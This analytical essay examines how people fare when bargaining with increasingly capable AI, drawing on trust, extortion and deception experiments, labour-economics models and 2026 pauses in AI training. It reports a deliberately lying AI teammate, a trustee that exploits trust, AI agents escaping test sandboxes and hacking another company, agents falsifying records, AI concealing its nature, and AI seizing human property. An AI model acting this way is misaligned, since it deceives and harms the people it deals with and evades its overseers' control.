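If the investor sends nothing, she keeps 20 units and the trustee gets nothing. Any amount she sends is tripled, so sending x units creates a surplus of 2x. She gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with random repayments, and found that they generally invested more after a larger share had come back. They then used a model of this behaviour to train one trustee to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first played with 209 people and the second with 155.

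The profit-seeking trustee started with high repayments to win trust. In the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to people who had invested very little. Later it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the fair trustee or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair trustee also repaid generously at first to encourage investment, but afterwards kept its repayments in proportion to what people sent. With the fair trustee, the gap between the two players' earnings was significantly smaller than in the other two conditions.

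The game and the training method were the same, so the trustee's objective determined how the money was divided. This is good evidence that capability doesn't by itself lead an agent to extract money from people, and equally good evidence that an agent with the wrong objective can use their trust against them. Without being programmed to, the profit-seeking trustee followed much the same plan as the seller who gives goods away at first and overcharges later.

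Whether an investor lost anything depends on the baseline. In an invented example, she invests 10 units in each of three rounds and gets back half of the tripled amount. She then invests 12 in each of the next six rounds and gets back a quarter, and finally invests 12 and gets nothing. She ends with 185 units and the trustee with 243. This is a transfer, because she would have had 200 if she had never invested. If somewhat better repayments had left her with more than 200, the trustee's large share would be capture.

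Even the fair trustee looks less fair when earnings are compared with what each player would have had without the investment. When an investor sent about 10, the trustee returned about 30% of what it received, leaving both players with roughly 20. But she would have had 20 without investing, so the trustee got nearly all the surplus. If she invests all 20 and each ends the round with 30, she gains 10 and the trustee gains 30. Splitting the surplus equally would leave her with 40 and the trustee with 20. An objective that sounds cooperative can therefore favour the AI, depending on which quantity its designers choose to equalise.

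An adversary also needs to know what kind of learner it faces, because in theory the strategy that exploits one kind may gain little from another. Dezfouli and colleagues' results in the game with two squares fit this. The adversary they trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the preferred square only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained on that algorithm. The adversary trained on the algorithm managed only 58% against the model of people.

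People also differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the same two kinds of task, choosing between two options and holding back at a rare signal. They fitted neural networks to people's choices, using networks so small that they could see which preference a person drifts toward if a given result keeps repeating. Under an adversary, the preference that people drifted toward after unrewarded choices reversed. People's behavior before any steering predicted how far they would move (absolute correlation 0.60), and 36% resisted. Those who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options at the start.

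A company could use people's early behaviour to pick out those who are easy to steer. George and colleagues propose using the same measurements for auditing, by fitting a small model to each user's records and flagging changes that fall outside the normal range. The auditor would need those records and a baseline for how people behave when nobody is steering them.

### A teammate that lies

In the trust game, the trustee gained from the investor's trust, while *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI whose only objective was for the other side to do badly. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with the AI as an assistant. In each round, every student answered alone, saw the others' and the AI's answers, discussed them with the team, and divided points among the three students and the AI according to whose answer she trusted. The team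 scored the points given to correct answers.

The AI was right 75% of the time for ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the next fifteen. When it lied, it agreed with the person who had been most accurate so far, if that person was wrong in that round, so its lie looked like support for a good player. It couldn't lie every time, because the students saw the correct answer after each round and would soon have stopped trusting it.

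The AI used a model of how trust changes to decide when to lie. With 13 teams, the model was a small neural network trained on data from the experiment, and the teams' scores fell significantly. With the other 12, it was a simple formula that counts successes and failures, and the drop in scores could have been chance. As in the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, the harm depended on how well the AI could predict people.

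Student teams facing the better attacker gave the AI's answers fewer and fewer points, but they had already lost much of their score by the time they distrusted it. They also failed to learn which of their human teammates was best. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the AI may have contributed to this by siding with the best player when that player was wrong, which made the player look worse.

The researchers then gave several language models the teams' chats and records and asked them to divide the points. All the models scored lower under attack. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored slightly higher than the human teams over the whole game, but it was one of the two models that lost the most from the attack. This was partly because those two did best when the AI was honest, so they had more to lose.

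This game was designed to be close to pure conflict, because the AI was rewarded when the team lost. Few companies would want such an assistant, so the study is more useful as a test of how fast people withdraw their trust. They did not withdraw it fast enough, even with fifteen rounds and immediate feedback.

### When people refuse to be extorted

Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a better test of resistance, because a person can hurt the extortioner by refusing to cooperate. In theory, though, she earns the most by cooperating in every round. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds against a program, without being told whether their opponent was a person or a computer. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which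 reanalyses the data, each player got €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got €0.50 and the other player got nothing.

The strongly extortionate program used an extortion factor of 3, while the strongly generous one aimed at mutual cooperation and never tried to come out ahead. The people's payoffs in this table follow from their total earnings, after subtracting the €10 that everyone got for turning up:

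| Program | Program's payoff per round | Person's payoff per round | Joint gain over mutual defection | Program's share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.19 | about €0.13 | €0.12 | 77% |
| Strongly generous | €0.24 | about €0.28 | €0.32 | 43% |

The harsher of the two extortionate programs got about three quarters of the gain, as expected from Press and Dyson's theory. But the gain was so small that the generous program earned more. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against the two extortionate programs and in 68% against the two generous ones.

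If people had always cooperated with the strong extortioner, it would have averaged about €0.37 a round and they would have averaged about €0.19. By cooperating less often, they gave up roughly €0.06 a round and cost the program €0.18. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning could explain part of the missing cooperation, but people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally hard to understand and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

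*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, published two years later, reached the opposite conclusion. Extortion may have done worse in the 2014 experiment because the game was too short and because people didn't know they were playing a program. An extortioner profits only once the other side has learned that it earns more by cooperating, and people still cooperated with the extortionate programs only about 40% of the time in the last ten rounds. Refusing to cooperate can win better terms from a human opponent but not from a program with a fixed strategy, so people who know they face such a program may stop resisting and accept what they can get.

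People would often deal with the same advanced AI for a long time and know that it is an AI. Both features suggest that resistance would be weaker than in 2014. But refusing to cooperate could work against an AI that adapts, unlike against a fixed program.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) tested extortion with people on both sides. It found that people try to extort one another, but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise cooperation collapses. This matches the difference between chicken, where the victim would do worse by leaving her inferior position, and games in which she has a good reason to leave it.

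Having more power also helps players extort. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compares players in a stronger position who did and didn't extort their partners, in a version of the game that allowed partners to be replaced. Of the 29 stronger players, the 13 who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the other 16. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the partners of players who didn't extort. Extortion was therefore associated with a 5-cent gain for the stronger player and a 6-cent loss for the partner. The players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may have contributed, but a partner who fears replacement has less room to refuse.

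Extortion can also continue when it doesn't pay in the game itself. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for outcompeting the partner. Partners gave up some of their own earnings to punish extortioners, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative when the bonus was available. An AI whose developer rewards it for beating the other side, instead of for what it earns, would be just as hard to discipline.

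### When people exploit machines

People exploit machines as well as defending themselves against them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reviews studies in which people cooperated significantly less with AI than with other people when they knew their partner was an AI. Researchers call this algorithm exploitation. People expect the machine to cooperate, and they take advantage of that, although they would treat a human partner better. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* cites a similar finding that people are less inclined to honour trust when an algorithm has placed it in them.

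In these cases people can exploit the more capable machine, which is the reverse of the usual worry. A machine that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gets nothing whenever the person defects. Pedestrians exploit the same weakness when they step in front of cautious self-driving cars, and so could anyone who notices that a language model will trade five chips for one. How much capability helps a machine in such a game depends on whether its designers let it retaliate.

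*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found, however, that exploitation of algorithms differs between countries, so the habit can't be a fixed part of how people see machines. It also depends on people knowing that their partner is a machine. In an earlier experiment cited by the study, AI got people to cooperate when they were unsure whether they faced a human or a program. An AI could therefore avoid being exploited by hiding what it is, and a rule that made it identify itself would help people but leave the AI worse off.

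### Small stakes and short games

Most of these experiments involved little money and ended within an hour or so.

| Experiment | Money at stake for a person | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | $100 budget, real belongings | one week |
| Chip game with AI help | average bonus of $4.50 | three games of nine turns |
| Trust game | about $2 if she never invests | ten rounds |
| Extortion | about €8 to €17 | 60 rounds |

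Larger stakes would probably make people more careful. Someone selling a house will look up what similar houses sold for, which few people would do for a box of ping-pong balls. That would limit a stronger agent's advantage in markets where prices are easy to compare, but not where every deal is private.

Larger stakes may make refusal harder to sustain. People who withheld cooperation from the strong extortioner gave up about €4 in total, a third of what they could have earned in the game. Many students will pay €4 to avoid being treated unfairly. A worker who gave up a third of a $3,000 monthly wage would lose $1,000 a month, and might have to give in before her employer did. In the experiment, punishing the extortioner cost the program three times as much as it cost the person. But the program had no other income, whereas an AI dealing with thousands of people would lose little of its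 income from one refusal.

A longer game gives both sides more time to learn. The students in the trivia game would have trusted the lying AI even less after fifty rounds, and an investor playing the ten-round trust game a second time would probably be more cautious. The AI would also collect more data about each of them. Which side learns faster probably depends on feedback. The students saw the right answer after every round, but most of the employees with weaker agents saw nothing wrong with their deals even with four sets of results in front of them.

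The trust game and the extortion experiments also limited the machine to making moves. It couldn't explain itself, apologise, make promises or ask what the person wanted. A language model can do all of these, which gives it more ways to build trust and to abuse it. A person can ask it questions in return, but she has to judge the answers without the payoff table that participants in the experiments had.

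## What people can fall back on as the capability gap grows

In a laboratory experiment, a student who refused to cooperate with an extortionate program still received at least €10. Outside the laboratory, people who refuse an AI's terms get what they can without it, and the competing views differ most over how good that alternative will be. Those who expect trade usually assume that people could go on living much as they do now, while those who expect a struggle over resources or control think AI could make the alternative worse.

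### A worse deal that both sides still want

In the earlier bargaining example, an AI gets 5 on its own, a human gets 2, and together they get 10. Suppose the human's outside option falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes.

| Human's outside option | Surplus | Final offer: AI, human | Equal split of the surplus: AI, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8, 2 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |

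If the AI makes a final offer, the human now gets 1 instead of 2. Both sides still prefer this deal to no deal. They produce no more than before, but the surplus has grown from 3 to 4 because it is measured from the outside options, and the human's has fallen. This is capture if the baseline is the new outside options, but a transfer of 1 from the human to the AI if the baseline is the old deal.

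An AI that can make final offers would therefore pay up to 1 to worsen her alternative, for instance by buying the firm that would otherwise hire her. If it spends 0.6, it gains 0.4 net and she loses 1, so together they are 0.6 worse off.

Her alternative can also get worse without anyone planning it. Suppose she gets out of practice, and her earning power without the AI falls by 10% for each year she relies on it. Each year for eight years, the AI offers slightly more than she could earn alone that year. If she compares each offer only with that year's alternative, she accepts every time. Her pay falls from 2 in the first year to about 0.96 in the eighth, for a total of about 11.4. She would have earned 16 if she had never relied on the AI.

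### Work

For most people, the alternative to a bad deal is a job somewhere else. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to wages once AI can do every kind of work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

His model has two premises. First, people learn how to do all valuable work with computing power, or compute, although some of it may take too much compute to be worth automating. Second, the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed without limiting growth.

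Restrepo proves that compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace her. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes 20 units of compute and each unit produces $2, she earns $40 an hour. (The numbers are invented.) She can't charge more, because customers would use compute instead.

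Labour's share of output is H/(Q + H). With H at 100, it falls as follows:

| Compute, Q | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 0.1% |

Total wages are the same in every row. Labour's share shrinks only because the rest of the economy grows.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck work for people. If only people did this work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so the economy would gain by putting compute into it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their wages there have to stay below the cost of automating it.

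By Restrepo's figures, the economy could eventually run 10^54 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^15 to 10^18. Ten billion brains would then add at most 10^28, a negligible part of the total. But he puts the combined capacity of today's computers at about 10^21, thousands of times less than that of eight billion brains, even at the lowest estimate per brain. This suggests that the end of the process is far off, although doing a person's job may take much less computing than simulating their brain.

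*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. This is weak evidence about a technology that could do every task, because earlier machines took over only some tasks and left others for people to move into.

### Leaving the AI economy

Restrepo also gives an argument for optimism based on the outside option. Workers could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce everything as they did before. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do all valuable work.) In a competitive economy, total wages can't fall below what people would earn in such a zone, so workers as a group are at least as well off as before. In the bargaining example, the zone would keep her outside option at 2.

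This works only if the AI economy has no use for the resources the zone needs. Suppose the human earns her 2 by growing food worth 3 on land that rents for 1. If AI companies bid the rent up to 2, she keeps only 1. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other resources are scarce. In Barnett's model, the supply of land is fixed and wages can fall below subsistence. That assumption about land is the main reason the two forecasts differ. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This is less reassuring for tenants than for landowners, because tenants don't collect the rents.

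Restrepo's guarantee covers total wages, so particular groups can still lose. If a shortage of compute limits automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is what AI can do, wages can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only one group of workers could perform. Those workers lose their best alternative just when they need to negotiate new terms.

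The guarantee also assumes that markets work efficiently. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can reliably tell them from the others. These machines spread until the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme case, but it shows that an economy can be highly productive without producing anything for people.

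Even if wages hold up, people lose the power to hurt anyone by refusing to work. In the formula, output without human labour is A × Q, which is what the owners of compute already receive. Workers in a general strike would lose their wages, while the owners' income would stay the same. Restrepo's title refers to this change. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy nobody would miss them.

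### Property and votes

People whose work is worth little could live on what they own or on government payments, but both depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people influence beyond voting and choosing what to buy, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI replaces people in those roles, elections may continue while governments have less reason to care about voters, even if no AI seeks power.

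Suppose a government raises 100 a year in taxes and would save 20 by ignoring a popular demand (these numbers are invented). If citizens pay 60 of the 100 and would withhold half of their share in protest, ignoring them costs the government 30, so it gives in. If AI companies pay 95 and citizens pay only 5, equally angry citizens who withhold half of their share cost the government 2.5, so it can ignore them.

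Oil states are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Even these governments need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders, but AI could replace them too. Oil wealth doesn't always undermine democracy, though. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Institutions built while a government depends on its citizens may therefore survive when it depends on them less. But Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need them at all.

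One remedy is to tax AI profits and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the bargaining example, a guaranteed income of 2 would protect the human from a fall in what she can earn. But a government that could cancel the payment could also demand something in return for continuing it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making what they need. Barnett's point that people could live well on a tiny share of a vast economy addresses relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

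People might see that they will lose their fallback and still not prevent it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. If each company or government gains by handing control to AI whatever its rivals do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and can all lose their fallback.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because progress could be interrupted. Households that lose income buy less, which could reduce investment in data centres, and voters might restrict AI while they still can. But an interruption would make a difference only if it came early enough and lasted long enough. Kulveit and colleagues rely on mechanisms and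 historical parallels, which provide little evidence of how fast people would lose power. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, which would help show how fast this is happening.

### The power to stop

People could also respond to bad terms by halting AI development, and some developers did so briefly in 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI suspended some training in the summer after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. It stopped training its most capable models in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security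 concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. At the end of November, OpenAI was training again and Anthropic's delay was still in force.

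These pauses are good evidence that developers could still stop training when they chose to, but weaker evidence of lasting control, because they were short and voluntary. OpenAI also had to repair its defences before resuming. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that, in tests, its agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet.

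A company that stops also loses ground to rivals that continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. Amodei supports slowing down but calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

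Pausing training leaves people with the AI they already have, but switching off AI that is in use returns them to their outside option. In the bargaining example, a human who gets 3.5 from a deal loses 1.5 by switching the AI off if she can earn 2 alone, and 2.5 if she can earn only 1. Her threat to switch it off therefore becomes less credible as her outside option gets worse, even if the switch works perfectly.

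OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting the capability gap between superintelligence and people. The limit would need to bind every leading developer, since one that ignored it could gain on those that followed it.

### Rival providers

A second AI provider improves the human's outside option directly. Suppose a rival AI can also earn 5 on its own and 10 with her. It would pay her up to 5 rather than lose the deal, so the first AI has to match that. The table shows what she gets when the first AI makes the final offer:

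| Situation | Human's payoff |
|---|---|
| No rival | 2 |
| Equally good rival | 5 |
| Rival that can produce only 8 with her | 3 |
| Equally good rival, but switching costs her 2 | 3 |
| Equally good rival that colludes with the first AI | 2 |

If an equally good AI competes with the one a person uses, she gets the whole surplus even though she is no more productive. Losing her records and settings when she leaves could easily create a switching cost, and the first AI gains by making that cost as high as possible. A rule that let her take her data with her would protect her even if she never switched.

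Rivals may also stop competing on price. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. The algorithms may keep prices high because they experiment too little with lower ones. Hadfield and Koh also warn that one company could sell agents to several competitors and design them to sustain high prices together, which would leave customers with no real alternative even if they had several shops to choose from.

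People may also have fewer competing firms to choose from. Firms stay limited in size partly because people take time to share information and need supervision. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could remove both limits and could use data from each job to do the next one better, so a few firms might come to dominate many industries.

OpenAI argues that competition between AI developers gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. Having many equally advanced developers also gets customers better terms, but it weakens human control by making it harder for any one developer to pause.

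### An agent on one's own side

An AI agent that represents the human can limit shaping, because it can keep records, compare prices and detect when the other side is training it to accept less. If it can also make counteroffers and wait as patiently as the other AI, the bargaining game changes, and the human's payoff can rise from 2, under a final offer, toward 3.5, an equal split.

Hadfield and Koh cite Schelling's point that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. Suppose a person's agent and another AI are dividing 10, and the AI gets 5 if there is no deal. If the person's agent will accept nothing below 4, the AI does better to concede 4 and keep 6 than to walk away. But the other side can use the same tactic, and if its agent refuses anything below 7, the two demands exceed 10 and there is no deal. Such tactics are easier with software because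 an owner can set an agent's preferences almost at will, and Hadfield and Koh fear a race to the bottom.

Her agent may also misunderstand what she wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for good matches among an unlimited number of other copies. The copies represent their owners with small errors. If enough different traits matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person.

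Having an agent doesn't protect a person if the other side's agent is much better. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. Depending on one provider is also risky, especially if the same company supplies the agents on both sides. And if a person's own agent becomes so capable that she can't judge its work, she has to rely on it sharing her goals, which turns her bargaining problem with the other AI into an assistance problem with her own agent.

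### Disclosure and consumer law

Disclosure rules mainly limit shaping. The seller who gave an item away for half the rounds and then charged $4 averaged $1.33 a round because the buyer didn't know the plan. If the law required the seller to announce it, the buyer would pay in the second half only when the item was worth $4 to her, which happens a quarter of the time. The seller would then average at most $0.50 a round, so it would do better with a fixed price, which earned it $1 a round. Privacy rules can also help by keeping a buyer's outside option secret.

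Disclosure does little for the human against a final offer, and in chicken it can even hurt her.

Enforcing consumer rules also requires someone to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that people and companies can be sued because they have legal identities, which AI agents lack. One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users increasingly give agents broad goals instead of exact instructions. Another solution is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize.

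Public records of broken promises could give agents another reason to keep their word, because customers could avoid agents with bad records. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify such records. Regulators could instead require licences for sensitive work, or allow agents to trade only on platforms that monitor them. All these protections become less reliable if regulators can't understand what they are monitoring.

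### Contracts that somebody can enforce

A contract can protect the human if her outside option, meaning what she could earn alone, later falls. Suppose she signs a ten-year agreement for 2 a year while she could still earn 2 alone. If her outside option then drops to 1, the AI would gain 1 a year by cutting her pay to 1, but the contract prevents this as long as breaking it would cost the AI more than that gain.

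Enforceable contracts can also change the game, as Salib and Goldstein argue in proposing that AIs be allowed to make them. Contracts fail when nobody can enforce the penalty, or when the stronger side can rewrite the law. They also can't cover everything in advance. If a contract fixes a worker's pay but not her hours, an AI could demand more work for the same pay.

AI agents may be able to enforce some agreements without a court. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that can read each other's source code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both sides use it, they cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. A side that switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects too. A person can't show anyone her source code,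 so she would need an agent to play for her. Researchers can't yet read a neural network's goals from its code, so this method works better for simple programs than for today's AI systems.

### How the game changes with the gap

For an AI that shares the human's goals and judges them correctly, the common-interest game fits every level of capability, and a wider gap simply lets it do more for her. For an AI with its own goals, the game changes as the gap grows. Here is an invented example:

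| Situation | AI alone | Human alone | Together | Human's payoff: equal split | Human's payoff: final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Wider gap | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Very wide gap, property secure | 100 | 2 | 103 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Very wide gap, AI can take her property | 104 | 0 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

When the gap is small, trade describes the relationship well because the surplus is large compared with what either side could earn alone. As the gap widens, the terms depend more on outside options, so the distributive view fits better. In the third row, the two sides still trade, but the surplus is small and the human lives mostly on what she already has.

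In the last row, the AI can take her resources and make 4 from them. It then gets 104 alone, more than the 103 the two could produce together, so there is no longer a deal that both sides prefer. The AI is no better at producing things than in the third row, but now nothing stops it from taking what she owns.

The contest over control determines which of those two rows applies. It is most like a game when either side could still win, which is roughly what Salib and Goldstein mean by moderate power. Once an AI with its own goals can overpower people while losing little, nothing they do can affect the result. If it can't, because its developers limited its capabilities or other powerful parties defend people's property, people and the AI can still trade even when the capability gap is very wide.

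People have more influence over which row they end up in while the AI still needs something from them. Under an equal split, the AI loses 2.5 if the human refuses in the first row, 1.5 in the second, 0.5 in the third and nothing in the last.
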